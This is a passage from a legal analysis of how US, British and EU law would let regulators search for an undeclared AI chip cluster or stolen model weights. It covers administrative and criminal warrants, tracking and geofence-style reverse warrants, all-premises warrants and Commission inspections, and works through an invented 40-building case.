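State agencies may have less freedom than federal ones to inspect without a warrant. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), five years after *Burger*.

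### Are AI data centres closely regulated?

The Tenth Circuit decides whether an industry is closely regulated by looking at whether it has a history of warrantless inspections, how extensive its regulations are, whether other jurisdictions regulate it in the same way, and how dangerous it would be without regulation. Most appeals courts that have considered danger since *Patel* treat it as one factor, but the Eighth Circuit seems to treat it as a requirement.

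The best argument for including AI data centres comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries. The Supreme Court refused to require a long history of regulation, because that would exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and suggest nuclear reactor licensing as one model for AI. Companies that run large clusters also know that chips are subject to export controls and that states are starting to regulate the most powerful models, so inspections would hardly surprise them.

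No current export rule or state AI law gives the owner of an American data centre reason to expect an inspection. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court noted that 38 other states had similar junkyard laws, but the Tenth Circuit was not persuaded by the fact that nine states allowed unannounced inspections of kennels like Johnson's. Congress couldn't make data centres a closely regulated industry just by authorising inspections, because courts don't count the disputed inspection clause as evidence of close regulation.

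Courts may also object to treating all data centres as one industry, because most data centres store emails, run payrolls and do other work that poses no special danger. The Tenth Circuit describes a 2023 case in which another appeals court refused to treat charter fishing boats like the rest of the fishing industry, and rejected a rule requiring them to transmit their GPS location. Owners of AI chips might use the same argument against a domestic tracking requirement.

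A company that only rents out data-centre space resembles a hotel in that it provides rooms, power and security, and often knows little about what its customers are doing. It would be hard to persuade a court that this business is inherently dangerous.

AI data centres are probably not closely regulated today. A narrower industry, such as operators of clusters above 12 million TPP, would be more likely to qualify if Congress required licences, detailed records and regular inspections. But inspectors looking for a hidden cluster would still have to show that a building belonged to that industry.

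Failing to register does not take a business out of a regulated industry. The junkyard owner in *Burger* lost even though he had neither a licence nor the required records. But the police could see that he was running a junkyard, whereas nobody can tell from the street whether a building contains 750 H100s. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) concluded that undeclared chemical sites would probably fall outside the warrant exception for regulated industries.

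A regulator may lose little by getting a warrant anyway. The usual reason for inspecting without one is to preserve surprise, but an agency can get a warrant without warning the operator. The Tenth Circuit also wants evidence from practice that warrants don't work, and nobody will have that evidence for AI clusters until an agency has tried using warrants to inspect them.

### Criminal warrants

A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to search the particular building. The Supreme Court has refused to express that standard as a percentage, but the standard does not require officers to be more likely right than wrong.

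*Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) gives some idea of how low the probability can be when there is probable cause. Police found cocaine in a car with three men inside, none of whom admitted owning it, and arrested all three. The Court upheld the arrest of one of them. If only one man had owned the drugs, the chance that it was any particular man was about a third. But the Court thought it reasonable to infer that the men were working together, which made the probability of guilt for each man higher than that.

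The same inference doesn't work for buildings. A cluster in one data centre does not make it more likely that there is another across town, unless investigators have evidence that the operator split it between sites. *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) is also a reason not to treat a group of suspects as one target. Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, but the Court held that this did not allow them to search every customer present.

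### Emergencies

Officials can sometimes enter without a warrant in an emergency. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court gave the examples of seizing rotten food and enforcing a quarantine. Under *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police may also enter to stop someone from destroying evidence, as long as they did not create the emergency by violating or threatening to violate the Fourth Amendment.

An operator who has started deleting logs or sending weights abroad could create such an emergency. Moving a cluster usually would not if it requires trucks and several days, because a federal judge can issue a warrant over the phone.

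In an emergency, officials don't have to wait for a judge, but they may still not know which building to enter. The Supreme Court suggested in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) that police could set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, even though this would mean stopping many innocent drivers. A government facing an equally urgent threat from a stolen model might rely on that remark. But stopping a car for a minute is much less intrusive than searching a data centre, and no court has said that this reasoning would allow a search of 40 buildings.

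### The invented case

The operator in the invented case is hiding the cluster, so it won't consent. It has no licence and its business is probably not closely regulated, which leaves an administrative warrant or a criminal warrant.

Each of the 40 buildings starts with a 2.5 percent chance of holding the cluster, which is far too low for a criminal warrant. Each criminal warrant needs its own probable cause, so applying for 40 of them would not help.

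Random inspections under an administrative plan would be lawful but slow. If the cluster stays where it is and inspectors never visit the same building twice, their chance of finding it is:

chance of finding the cluster = number of buildings inspected ÷ 40

Inspecting ten buildings gives a 25 percent chance of inspecting the one that holds the copy of the model, and a 95 percent chance requires inspecting 38. If the operator moved the copy to a random building before each visit, inspectors would need 119 visits for the same 95 percent chance.

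In the earlier example, electricity records narrowed the search to five buildings with an unexplained load of about 1 megawatt, each with about a 17 percent chance of holding the cluster. A judge would probably still refuse a criminal warrant for any of them. But if the regulator already had a plan to inspect every building in the region with an unexplained load of that size, all five would qualify for administrative warrants, and inspecting them all would give an 84 percent chance of finding the cluster.

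An administrative warrant is therefore the remaining option, provided that the regulator wrote the plan before the investigation began. If it wrote the plan after identifying the operator, a judge could reasonably see the plan as an attempt to avoid the requirements for a criminal warrant.

The inspections could also produce the evidence for a criminal warrant. If inspectors visited four of the five buildings and found nothing, the chance that the cluster was in the fifth would rise to about 51 percent. In the earlier example, a delivery driver's account raised the chance for one building to about two in three without any inspections. That would probably be enough for a criminal warrant if the judge believed the driver and hiding a cluster was a crime.

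A plan that selects buildings by their electricity use can't identify one that holds a copy of the model on a drive. A warrant to count chips also wouldn't let inspectors go through every file on the premises. The Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that inspectors must stay within the scope of their warrant, and that defining this scope is particularly important for documents. The regulator would probably need a criminal warrant to search for the copy, and a witness who could say where the operator keeps it.

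## Describing an unknown location in a US warrant

A US search warrant has to identify a place, but not necessarily by its street address. In *Steele v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court said that a description is good enough if officers can, with reasonable effort, work out which place the judge meant. "The cage that this company rents on the second floor" would probably meet that test, because officers could identify the cage from the landlord's records. A warrant for "wherever this company keeps its undeclared chips" would not, because officers would have to search buildings to learn which place it covered.

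American judges have nevertheless approved some searches before anyone knew where they would take place. Their orders specified something else, such as an object or a person, and limited what officers could do until they found the location.

| Technique | What the order specifies | Use for chips | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking warrant | An object and a time limit | Good, if investigators can reach a server before delivery | Poor, unless the weights travel on a physical drive |
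| Roving wiretap | A person | None today, but a possible model for a new law | The same |
| Anticipatory warrant | An address and an event that must happen first | Good for a delivery to a known building | Good for a drive in the post, but not for a network transfer |
| Remote search under Rule 41(b)(6) | A computer, for example by the website it connects to | Could reveal the network address of a cluster that is online | Could find a copy on a connected computer |
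| Reverse warrant | Criteria for searching a company's records | Could pick out likely buildings or tenants | Poor, unless the copying left a record |

### Tracking an object

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal drug agents learned that several men had ordered 50 gallons of ether to extract cocaine from clothing. With the seller's agreement, the agents put a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in one of the cans of ether. They tracked the can for months through a series of houses and warehouses.

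The Supreme Court held that monitoring a tracking beeper inside a private home was a search. The government had argued that it could not get a warrant for such tracking because the purpose was to find the very place the warrant would have to describe. The Court replied that agents could still describe the object, explain why they wanted to track it, and state how long the tracking would last, and that this was enough for a warrant.

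Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal search warrants, now covers warrants for tracking devices. The warrant must identify the person or property that officers will track. Officers can use the device for up to 45 days, and a judge can extend this period for good cause.

This technique suits AI servers well. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. A regulator could also put a tracker in a new server or replacement part if it could get to the hardware before the operator did. Adding one later would be harder, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car was itself a search. For a cluster that is already running, a tracked replacement part may be the best chance of locating it.

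One of the warehouses in *Karo* resembles a shared data centre. The beeper showed only that the can of ether was somewhere in the building, and the agents found the right locker by its smell. The Court held that the monitoring was not a search of the locker, but said it would have been if the beeper had revealed which locker held the can. By the same reasoning, officials may not need a warrant for a tracker that reveals only which data centre a server is in. They probably need one if the tracker can show which tenant's cage holds the server.

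A tracking warrant does not let officers enter the place where the object ends up. In *Karo*, the agents got a separate warrant before searching the house in Taos, New Mexico, to which they had traced the can.

### Naming a person instead of a place

An ordinary wiretap order specifies a phone line or a place. Under 18 U.S.C. 2518(11), a judge can approve a roving wiretap, which names a person instead. To intercept phone calls or electronic messages this way, investigators must show that the person's actions, such as constantly changing phones, could defeat an ordinary order. They may intercept them only while it is reasonable to presume the person is near the device. To hide a microphone, investigators must explain why they can't practically name the place, and they can't start recording until they have identified it. A senior Justice Department official must approve either type of application.

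In 1989, the FBI used an order of this kind to record a Mafia induction ceremony in a house in Medford, Massachusetts. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *United States v. Bianco* (1993).

Section 2518(11) covers only the interception of communications, so officials could not use it to look for chips. Congress could write a similar law for operators that keep moving their clusters, letting inspectors enter any building they had identified as the operator's. But naming the operator does little to protect the landlord and the other tenants. In *Steagald v. United States* (1981), federal agents with a warrant to arrest a fugitive searched another man's house because they thought the fugitive was there. The Supreme Court held that they needed a search warrant for the house. It mentioned an earlier case in which Baltimore police looking for two suspects had searched about 300 homes.

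A roving inspection law would be much easier to defend legally if a judge had to approve each building before inspectors went in, but it would then save little time compared with an ordinary warrant.

### Waiting for a delivery

An anticipatory warrant names a place but lets officers search it only after a particular event. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), a man ordered an illegal video from a website run by an undercover postal inspector. A judge approved a search of his house on the basis that officers would wait until someone had taken the parcel containing the video inside. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of warrant, which requires probable cause to believe both that the event will happen and that the evidence will then be in the place named.

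A regulator could use such a warrant if it knew that an operator was about to receive servers at a particular building. The warrant would be much less useful if the servers might go to any of five buildings. The regulator could apply for five warrants, each taking effect only if the servers arrived at that address, but if nothing distinguished the buildings, each would have only a one in five chance of receiving them. The regulator could not avoid this problem by asking to search wherever the operator received the servers. In *United States v. Ricciardelli* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a warrant for a man's home because it was triggered when he received a parcel, which could have happened anywhere.

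It would be simpler to track the servers to a building and then phone a judge for a warrant. This would not work for weights sent over a network, because the transfer could finish before the judge had read the application.

### Searching a computer without knowing where it is

In 2013, federal investigators in Texas wanted to hack into a computer that someone had used to get into another person's email and bank account. They didn't know who was using the computer or where it was, so their application referred to a "target computer at premises unknown". Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused the warrant because Rule 41 generally limited him to searches within his own district, and investigators had not shown that the computer was there. He also thought they had not explained how they would avoid infecting an innocent person's computer, or a public one in a library or internet café.

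The same territorial limit caused problems in the Playpen cases. Playpen was a website for child abuse images on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. The FBI seized the site in early 2015 and ran it from Virginia for about two weeks. A magistrate judge in Virginia authorised the FBI to send a program to the computer of anyone who logged in. The program made each computer send the FBI its real internet address and a few other identifying details. The FBI collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries.

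Most courts that considered the issue thought the warrant was particular enough, because it covered only computers whose users had chosen to log in to an illegal site. But several federal appeals courts held that the judge had no authority to approve searches outside her district.

Rule 41(b)(6), which took effect in December 2016, largely solved this problem. If someone has used technology to conceal which district a computer is in, a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can now authorise a remote search. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the person whose computer they searched. The committee that drafted the change left the courts to decide how specifically the Fourth Amendment requires such a warrant to describe its target.

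Officials could use the rule against a hidden cluster that offered a forbidden model to customers over Tor. The rule would let them search a computer remotely but not enter a building. In the Playpen cases, the FBI found out from internet providers which homes the internet addresses belonged to, then applied for ordinary warrants to search those homes. Officials could trace a cluster's network address to a data centre in the same way.

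The rule is much less useful if the operator uses the model only internally, because investigators may have no way to connect to the cluster. It also doesn't cover an operator that simply refuses to say where its chips are, because the operator has not used technology to conceal them.

### The three steps of a reverse warrant

The best-known kind of reverse warrant is a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

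The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* concerned the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The robber escaped with $195,000. Cameras had recorded him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They got a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. Google and the police then followed three steps:

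1. Google provided location data, without names, for every phone recorded within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. There were 19 users.
2. The police selected nine of the 19. Google provided two hours of data on their movements, including movements outside the 150-metre circle.
3. The police selected three of the nine, and Google provided their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One of them was Okello Chatrie.

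On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location because they carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and other private places. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because the data was Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented.

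The decision does not forbid geofence warrants. The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, to decide whether this warrant was particular enough and had probable cause at each step. In September, Chatrie's side asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant unconstitutional (Quinlan, 2026, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*). In October, the court set the case for argument (Mealey's, 2026, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*), so the warrant's validity remains unsettled.

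### Can a reverse warrant be particular enough?

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant. The warrant in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal worker in Mississippi, covered one hour and about 98,000 square metres. But the Congressional Research Service explains that Google had to search the records of all 592 million Location History users to find out who had been there. Although the search produced few results, the court considered it a general rummaging through everyone's data on behalf of officers who had no idea whom they were looking for.

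Colorado's supreme court reasoned differently in *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about a fatal arson. Police had asked Google who had searched for the address of the house in the two weeks before the fire, and Google identified five internet addresses. The court acknowledged that Google had to search a huge database, but thought the narrow search terms greatly reduced the intrusion.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Stanford law professor Orin Kerr also argues that geofence warrants are not inherently general. He considers the first step in *Chatrie* sufficiently particular because it was narrowly limited in time and area, but finds the validity of the second step unclear. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt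 to narrow down the list" and gave no criteria. The officers at first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Jackson objected that no judge had checked whether the officers had good reason to learn more about the people they chose.

Judge Nicole Berner of the Fourth Circuit had suggested a different division in 2025. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) explains that Berner saw no Fourth Amendment concerns in the first step but would have required a warrant for the other two. The Supreme Court's holding makes this view harder to sustain, but Berner, Kerr and Jackson all saw a greater problem once the police began choosing individuals.

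Officers can deal with that problem by going back to the judge. The Congressional Research Service describes a county detective in Minnesota who got an additional warrant before Google revealed any names. This would not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which objected to the first step. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court may add another view, because it agreed in October 2026 to hear a geofence case (Lowrey, 2026, *Pa. Justices To Review Geofence Challenge Post-Chatrie*).

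Geofence warrants may matter less in future, because in July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices and says it can no longer answer such requests. But the legal arguments also apply to other databases. A regulator could ask an electricity company which buildings have a steady load of about 1 megawatt, or ask a landlord which tenants rent at least 20 racks. These are also reverse searches, but they would involve dozens of businesses instead of hundreds of millions of people, a difference that even the Fifth Circuit might find important.

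### Are chip-location records as private as phone records?

US officials could probably get the location records from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service with a subpoena, because most of the reasoning in *Chatrie* doesn't apply to them. An H100 stays in a rack, so its location doesn't reveal anyone's visits to a doctor's office or a political meeting. The Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they had shared with their bank, and *Chatrie* distinguished that case without overruling it.

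A chip's owner still has some reasonable arguments. In *Karo*, the Court protected information about a can of ether because that information revealed what was inside a private home. Businesses also have Fourth Amendment rights in areas closed to the public. A data centre is less private than a home, but records placing a chip in a particular locked cage would be more sensitive than records placing it somewhere in Malaysia.

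Gorsuch's approach could help the owner more than Kagan's, because it depends on property rights rather than on how intimate the information is. He thought it important that Google's agreement called the data the user's own and let the user edit or delete it. If a Fleet Intelligence contract gave customers similar rights, they could argue that the records were their property. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so courts may not accept the argument.

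Courts have started to disagree about other records of where objects have been. In *United States v. Kyle* (2026), a sheriff's deputy in Oklahoma had used licence-plate camera databases to look up more than 50 sightings of a rented car over about 30 days. Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* reports that the judge considered this a search because it reconstructed the driver's movements. A week later, a county judge in Ohio found no privacy right that would restrict police use of such data, according to Jalopnik's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*. Even the Oklahoma decision was about the driver's privacy, and tracking a chip would not normally reveal a person's movements.

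The form of the request also matters. If investigators ask Nvidia where 750 chips, listed by serial number, last reported from, they are looking for particular objects that they have reason to think someone is hiding. If they ask for every undeclared chip in a city, they are searching the records of many lawful owners, which is much more like the warrant in *Smith*. Investigators who have enough evidence for a warrant should probably get one in either case, since it would take little effort and avoid a dispute over whether they needed it.

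### Describing model weights

A warrant for data has to distinguish the files officers want from everything else on the same drives. Officers often can't separate those files on the spot, so Rule 41 lets them copy storage devices first and review the contents later. As a result, they often take far more data than they have grounds to keep, which lawyers call overseizure.

In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players, but they took files with the results of hundreds of other people and tried to use them. A federal appeals court upheld orders to return the records. In a separate opinion, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski recommended a search protocol in which specialists or an independent third party would separate the relevant files and keep the rest from the investigators.

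Courts do not generally require search protocols, but prosecutors can later lose evidence if a warrant lacks one. In *United States v. Chu* (2026), the warrants listed 13 categories of evidence but put no limits on how agents reviewed the data. Steptoe's *When a Responsive Text Does Not Make the Entire Thread Responsive* (2026) explains that agents kept whole message threads because each contained a small amount of relevant material. Some of the messages were from far outside the relevant period or were with close family members. The judge ruled that this went beyond the warrants and suppressed certain threads, so prosecutors could not use them at trial.

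Copying everything in a shared data centre would be impractical as well as excessive. A few racks of storage can hold a petabyte of data, which takes about nine days to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Officers would therefore usually have to search for the weights on site.

"All AI models on the premises" would be a bad description, because most of those models would be lawful and many would belong to other tenants. The model's name alone would be too narrow, because the operator could rename the file. A better warrant would let officers seize:

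- any file whose SHA-256 hash is on an attached list;
- any file or set of files that contains model weights and matches a reference copy of model X, using the method and threshold in an attached protocol, even if someone has quantised the model or trained it further;
- logs showing who copied or opened those files after a stated date, and any keys needed to decrypt them.

Under the protocol, officers would check hashes first and run the slower comparison only on files that could plausibly contain weights. A minimum file size would exclude most emails and documents. But an operator can split a model into thousands of small pieces, so the protocol would have to let officers consider files together. The protocol should also cover encrypted files. It could let officers copy them from the operator's own storage and keep them sealed until a judge decides whether anyone may examine them.

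A developer might also argue that weights are a form of expression. If a court agreed, it could require the warrant to describe them as precisely as the Supreme Court required for books in *Stanford v. Texas*. Hashes and a fixed comparison method would be a good way to meet that standard, because they leave officers very little to decide.

### What happens if the warrant is invalid

If officers search under an invalid warrant, the court may suppress the evidence. But under the good-faith exception from *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can generally still use it if the officers reasonably relied on the judge's approval.

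Courts have often used the exception to admit evidence from searches that used new techniques. In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence anyway. The Fifth Circuit did the same in *Smith*, as did the appeals courts that found fault with the Playpen warrant. Judge Roger Gregory of the Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Chatrie* because he thought no reasonable officer could have believed the search was lawful (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2025). The Supreme Court did not decide whether the exception applied, and the Fourth Circuit can now reconsider that question.

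Officials should not rely on the good-faith exception when designing a warrant. The exception doesn't apply if they misled the judge, for example by leaving out evidence that the cluster was somewhere else. It also doesn't apply if the warrant describes the place or things so poorly that no reasonable officer could think it was valid, and "wherever the chips may be" might well fail that test. Good faith is also harder to claim once a court has ruled against a technique, so officers in Texas who today used a geofence warrant like the one in *Smith* would have a weaker claim than the officers in that case.

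Suppression may matter less to a regulator that mainly wants to shut down a cluster. In *Smith Steel Casting Co. v. Brock* (1986), a workplace-safety case, the Fifth Circuit held that an agency could use illegally obtained evidence to make a company correct a hazard, but not to impose penalties unless the good-faith exception applied. A court that followed this approach might let a regulator order an operator to switch off an undeclared cluster even if the regulator could not fine the operator. A court also would not normally return a copy of a model that was illegal to possess.

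A person can ask a court to suppress evidence only if the search violated that person's own rights. If inspectors unlawfully searched 39 unrelated data centres before finding the cluster in the fortieth, the cluster's operator could challenge the search of its own room, but could not use the earlier searches to get the evidence excluded. Tenants of the other 39 might be able to sue, although officials are often immune from damages claims.

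### The invented case

Suppose that deliberately hiding a cluster is a crime, and the regulator is working with criminal investigators. They know who the operator is, but it may have rented space through a shell company, so asking the 40 landlords for its name might not be enough. Investigators could ask a judge for a staged order along these lines:

> 1. Within three days, the electricity companies serving the 40 buildings in Schedule A must provide hourly readings for each building for the past six months. Investigators may use these readings only to find buildings with an unexplained steady load of between 0.8 and 1.5 megawatts.
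> 2. Investigators must file a shortlist of no more than five buildings and show how each meets the test in paragraph 1. If the judge approves the shortlist, the landlords must list all tenants who rent at least 20 racks and whose leases began within 60 days after the chips' delivery. The landlords must use code numbers instead of names and include each tenant's electricity use.
> 3. Investigators must return to the judge before learning any tenant's name. To enter a building, they must apply for a search warrant that gives its address, identifies the room or cage, and explains why the evidence is probably there.
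> 4. This order does not authorise anyone to enter a building. It expires after 30 days. Investigators must seal the records of every tenant they do not select and delete them when the case ends.

No US statute provides for a single order exactly like this. Investigators could do much the same with subpoenas and separate warrants, but they would need legal authority to stop the landlords from warning the operator. A legislature creating an inspection power could include both the staged order and a temporary duty of secrecy.

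The order is stricter than the warrant in *Chatrie*, which only required investigators to try to narrow the list. The order requires them to narrow it using fixed criteria and to return to the judge before they learn anyone's name. According to Police1, courts reviewing geofence warrants are likely to consider how many uninvolved people are affected and what evidence is needed to reveal identities, and the order addresses both. A judge in the Fifth Circuit might still object to the first stage, although the electricity companies would have to search the records of only 40 buildings.

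In the earlier example, electricity records produced a shortlist of five buildings, each with about a 17 percent chance of holding the cluster. Suppose the landlords' records would show a matching tenant in the right building 90 percent of the time, and in any other shortlisted building 5 percent of the time. If only one of the five had a matching tenant, the chance that the cluster was there would rise to about 93 percent. Investigators could then apply for a criminal warrant to search that tenant's room. If two buildings had matching tenants, each would have about a 48 percent chance, and a judge might reasonably approve a warrant for both.

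An order with the following wording would be a general warrant:

> Officers may enter any of the 40 buildings in Schedule A, and any other place where they believe the operator may be keeping AI chips or model weights, and may seize any computers or storage devices they find.

The second part closely resembles the old writ of assistance, because it lets officers choose where to go and covers the property of every tenant they find there. Adding the serial numbers of the 750 chips would fix the description of the things but not of the place. Deleting "any other place" would leave 40 definite addresses, but investigators would still lack probable cause for each of them.

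Investigators using the staged order are also unlikely to find a copy of the model on a drive elsewhere. The final search warrant could cover storage devices in the tenant's room and describe the weights by hash and by comparison with the reference copy. If logs there showed that someone had copied the model to an office across town, investigators would have to go back to the judge with the new address, and by then the operator would know about the search.

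## British and European orders that name an organisation instead of an address

Some British and European orders name a company and cover whatever premises it controls, so investigators who trace a cluster to a new building don't have to go back to a judge with its address, as they would in the US. Approval of such an order depends mainly on good evidence about the company, which is the kind of evidence a regulator looking for a hidden cluster is most likely to have.

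| Order | What it names | Who approves it | How officials may enter a place it does not list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises warrant (England and Wales) | A person or company, and any addresses police can list | A magistrate or judge | With a police inspector's written approval |
| Thematic equipment interference warrant (UK) | People, organisations, equipment or an activity | A minister or law enforcement chief, then a senior judge | Its purpose is to obtain data, not to inspect premises |
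| Article 20 inspection (EU) | A company, a subject matter and a purpose | The European Commission, and sometimes a national court | If the place is part of the company's own premises |
| Article 21 inspection (EU) | Someone else's premises, such as a manager's home | The European Commission and a national court | Only with a new decision and court approval |

### All premises warrants in England and Wales

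Police in England and Wales often apply for search warrants under section 8 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE). The magistrate must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence serious enough for a jury trial (an indictable offence), and that the premises hold relevant evidence likely to be of substantial value to the investigation.

Until 2006, police had to list every address they wanted to search under section 8. They can now apply for an all premises warrant, which covers any premises that a named person or company occupies or controls. The magistrate must be satisfied of two more things:

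1. The details of the offence give reasonable grounds to believe that police need to search premises they have not listed.
2. It is not reasonably practicable to list all the premises that the person occupies or controls and that police might need to search.

The second condition prevents police from using these warrants just to save paperwork. A magistrate would probably find it met if an operator kept renting new rooms through different subsidiaries.

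According to Police Professional's *Policing powers*, police must still list the addresses they can, and the warrant must identify what they are looking for as far as practicable. An officer of at least the rank of inspector must give written approval before police enter an unlisted address. The warrant lasts for three months. The magistrate can allow unlimited visits to the same premises if this is necessary to achieve the warrant's purpose.

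The inspector's approval is a fairly weak safeguard. Nobody outside the police has to approve the new address, and PACE sets no threshold for how likely it must be that the evidence is there. The rules on the warrant itself are stricter. Under section 15, a search is unlawful if it does not comply with PACE's requirements for issuing and carrying out warrants, and a judgment published by The National Archives describes that section as the principal safeguard.

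Section 8 does not cover "special procedure material", which includes business files that someone holds in confidence. A cloud company usually promises to keep its customers' files confidential, so a customer's model weights would probably count as special procedure material. To search for them, police would have to apply to a more senior judge, who can also issue an all premises warrant on similar conditions. An operator's weights on its own servers probably would not count, unless it had received the model under a confidentiality agreement.

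### When a warrant can cover a class of property

*Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021) concerned how broadly a warrant can describe its target. Section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise the intelligence agencies to interfere with property specified in a warrant, and the agencies had relied on it to hack computers. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies.

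In 2016 the tribunal decided that one warrant could cover a whole class of property. It thought eighteenth-century hostility to general warrants did not help interpret a modern statute. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the ordinary courts could review the tribunal's decisions, even though another law appeared to prevent this.

The High Court then rejected the tribunal's interpretation. It drew on *Entick v Carrington* and other cases from the same period, and held that Parliament must use clear words to allow general warrants. Section 5 had no such words. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2022) later summarised the judgment as holding that a section 5 warrant is lawful if the property is "objectively ascertainable on the face of the warrant".

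A warrant can therefore cover property that nobody has listed item by item, as long as officers do not have to decide for themselves whose property it covers. A warrant for "every server that Company X owns" would probably be valid, because officers can check ownership, but one for "every server that someone is using to hide a forbidden model" probably would not, because officers would have to judge who was hiding what.

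### Thematic warrants

Parliament has replaced section 5 for most hacking of computers in Britain with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which does use clear words. Section 101 allows an equipment interference warrant to cover the equipment of a named organisation, of a group of people with a common purpose, or of several people or organisations in one investigation. A warrant can also cover equipment at several locations, or equipment that may be used for a particular kind of activity. Lawyers call the broader versions thematic warrants.

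A minister approves these warrants for the intelligence agencies, and a law enforcement chief approves them for the police. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then agree, but in urgent cases can do so after the warrant is issued. The warrant must normally name or describe the people and organisations it covers as far as reasonably practicable, and it lasts for six months.

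Liberty, another campaign group, challenged thematic warrants as part of a wider case against the 2016 Act, but the High Court (2019) rejected the challenge. The 2021 judgment did not undo that result, because it concerned what the wording of section 5 allowed, not whether Parliament could permit broader warrants.

Investigators could use a thematic warrant to get into an operator's network and find out which building its chips are in. The warrant is for obtaining communications and other information from equipment, so they would still need a separate warrant to enter the building and count the chips. The police can use a thematic warrant only for serious crime, and failing to fill in a declaration might not qualify as one.

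### Competition inspections by the European Commission

The European Commission enforces EU competition law under Regulation 1/2003. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, land and vehicles, examine and copy business records, seal rooms, and question staff. To make an inspection compulsory, the Commission must adopt a decision that states the subject matter, purpose and starting date (EUR-Lex, 2009). The Commission addresses the decision to an "undertaking", roughly a business and the subsidiaries it controls. The regulation does not require the decision to list addresses.

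If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission can fine it up to 1 percent of its annual turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal continues. The inspectors cannot force entry themselves and must ask the national authorities for help. In some countries a court must approve the use of force, and the Commission can apply for this approval in advance.

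The national court checks that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive. It can ask the Commission to explain its suspicions, but it cannot demand the evidence in the Commission's file or refuse authorisation because it thinks the inspection is unnecessary. Only the EU courts can decide whether the decision is lawful.

Article 21 has stricter rules for premises that are not the company's own, such as a manager's home. The Commission must have a reasonable suspicion that business records relevant to a serious violation are there, and a national court must always approve the inspection. The court has to consider how likely the records are to be at that address.

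This is much closer to the American approach. EU law requires evidence about a particular building unless it is part of the suspected company's own premises.

### What the EU courts require

The leading case is *Hoechst v Commission* (1989). In January 1987, Commission inspectors arrived at Hoechst, a German chemical company, to look for evidence of a plastics cartel. The company turned them away. The Court of Justice held that inspectors do not have to identify documents in advance, because a right of entry would be little use if they could only ask for files they already knew about. But it held that they need the national authorities' help to enter by force, and must respect the safeguards in national law.

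In *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002), a French court asked how much it could check before authorising a search of a starch producer. The Court of Justice answered that the Commission must describe the suspected violation, the company's apparent role and the evidence sought. The Commission must also explain why its suspicion is well founded, but it need not show the national court the underlying documents. Regulation 1/2003 now contains much the same rules.

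The Commission does not need a court's approval for every inspection. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), a case the German railway company brought after inspectors searched its offices in March 2011. The court reasoned that the company could get a full review by the EU courts afterwards.

Deutsche Bahn still won part of its case, because the Court annulled two later inspection orders. The first order covered discounts on electricity for trains, but before that inspection began, the Commission had also told the inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used these to order the two later inspections. Inspectors can act on evidence of another violation that they find by chance, but the Commission should not have briefed them to look for it. By the same rule, inspectors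 sent to find undeclared chips could not be briefed to look for tax fraud.

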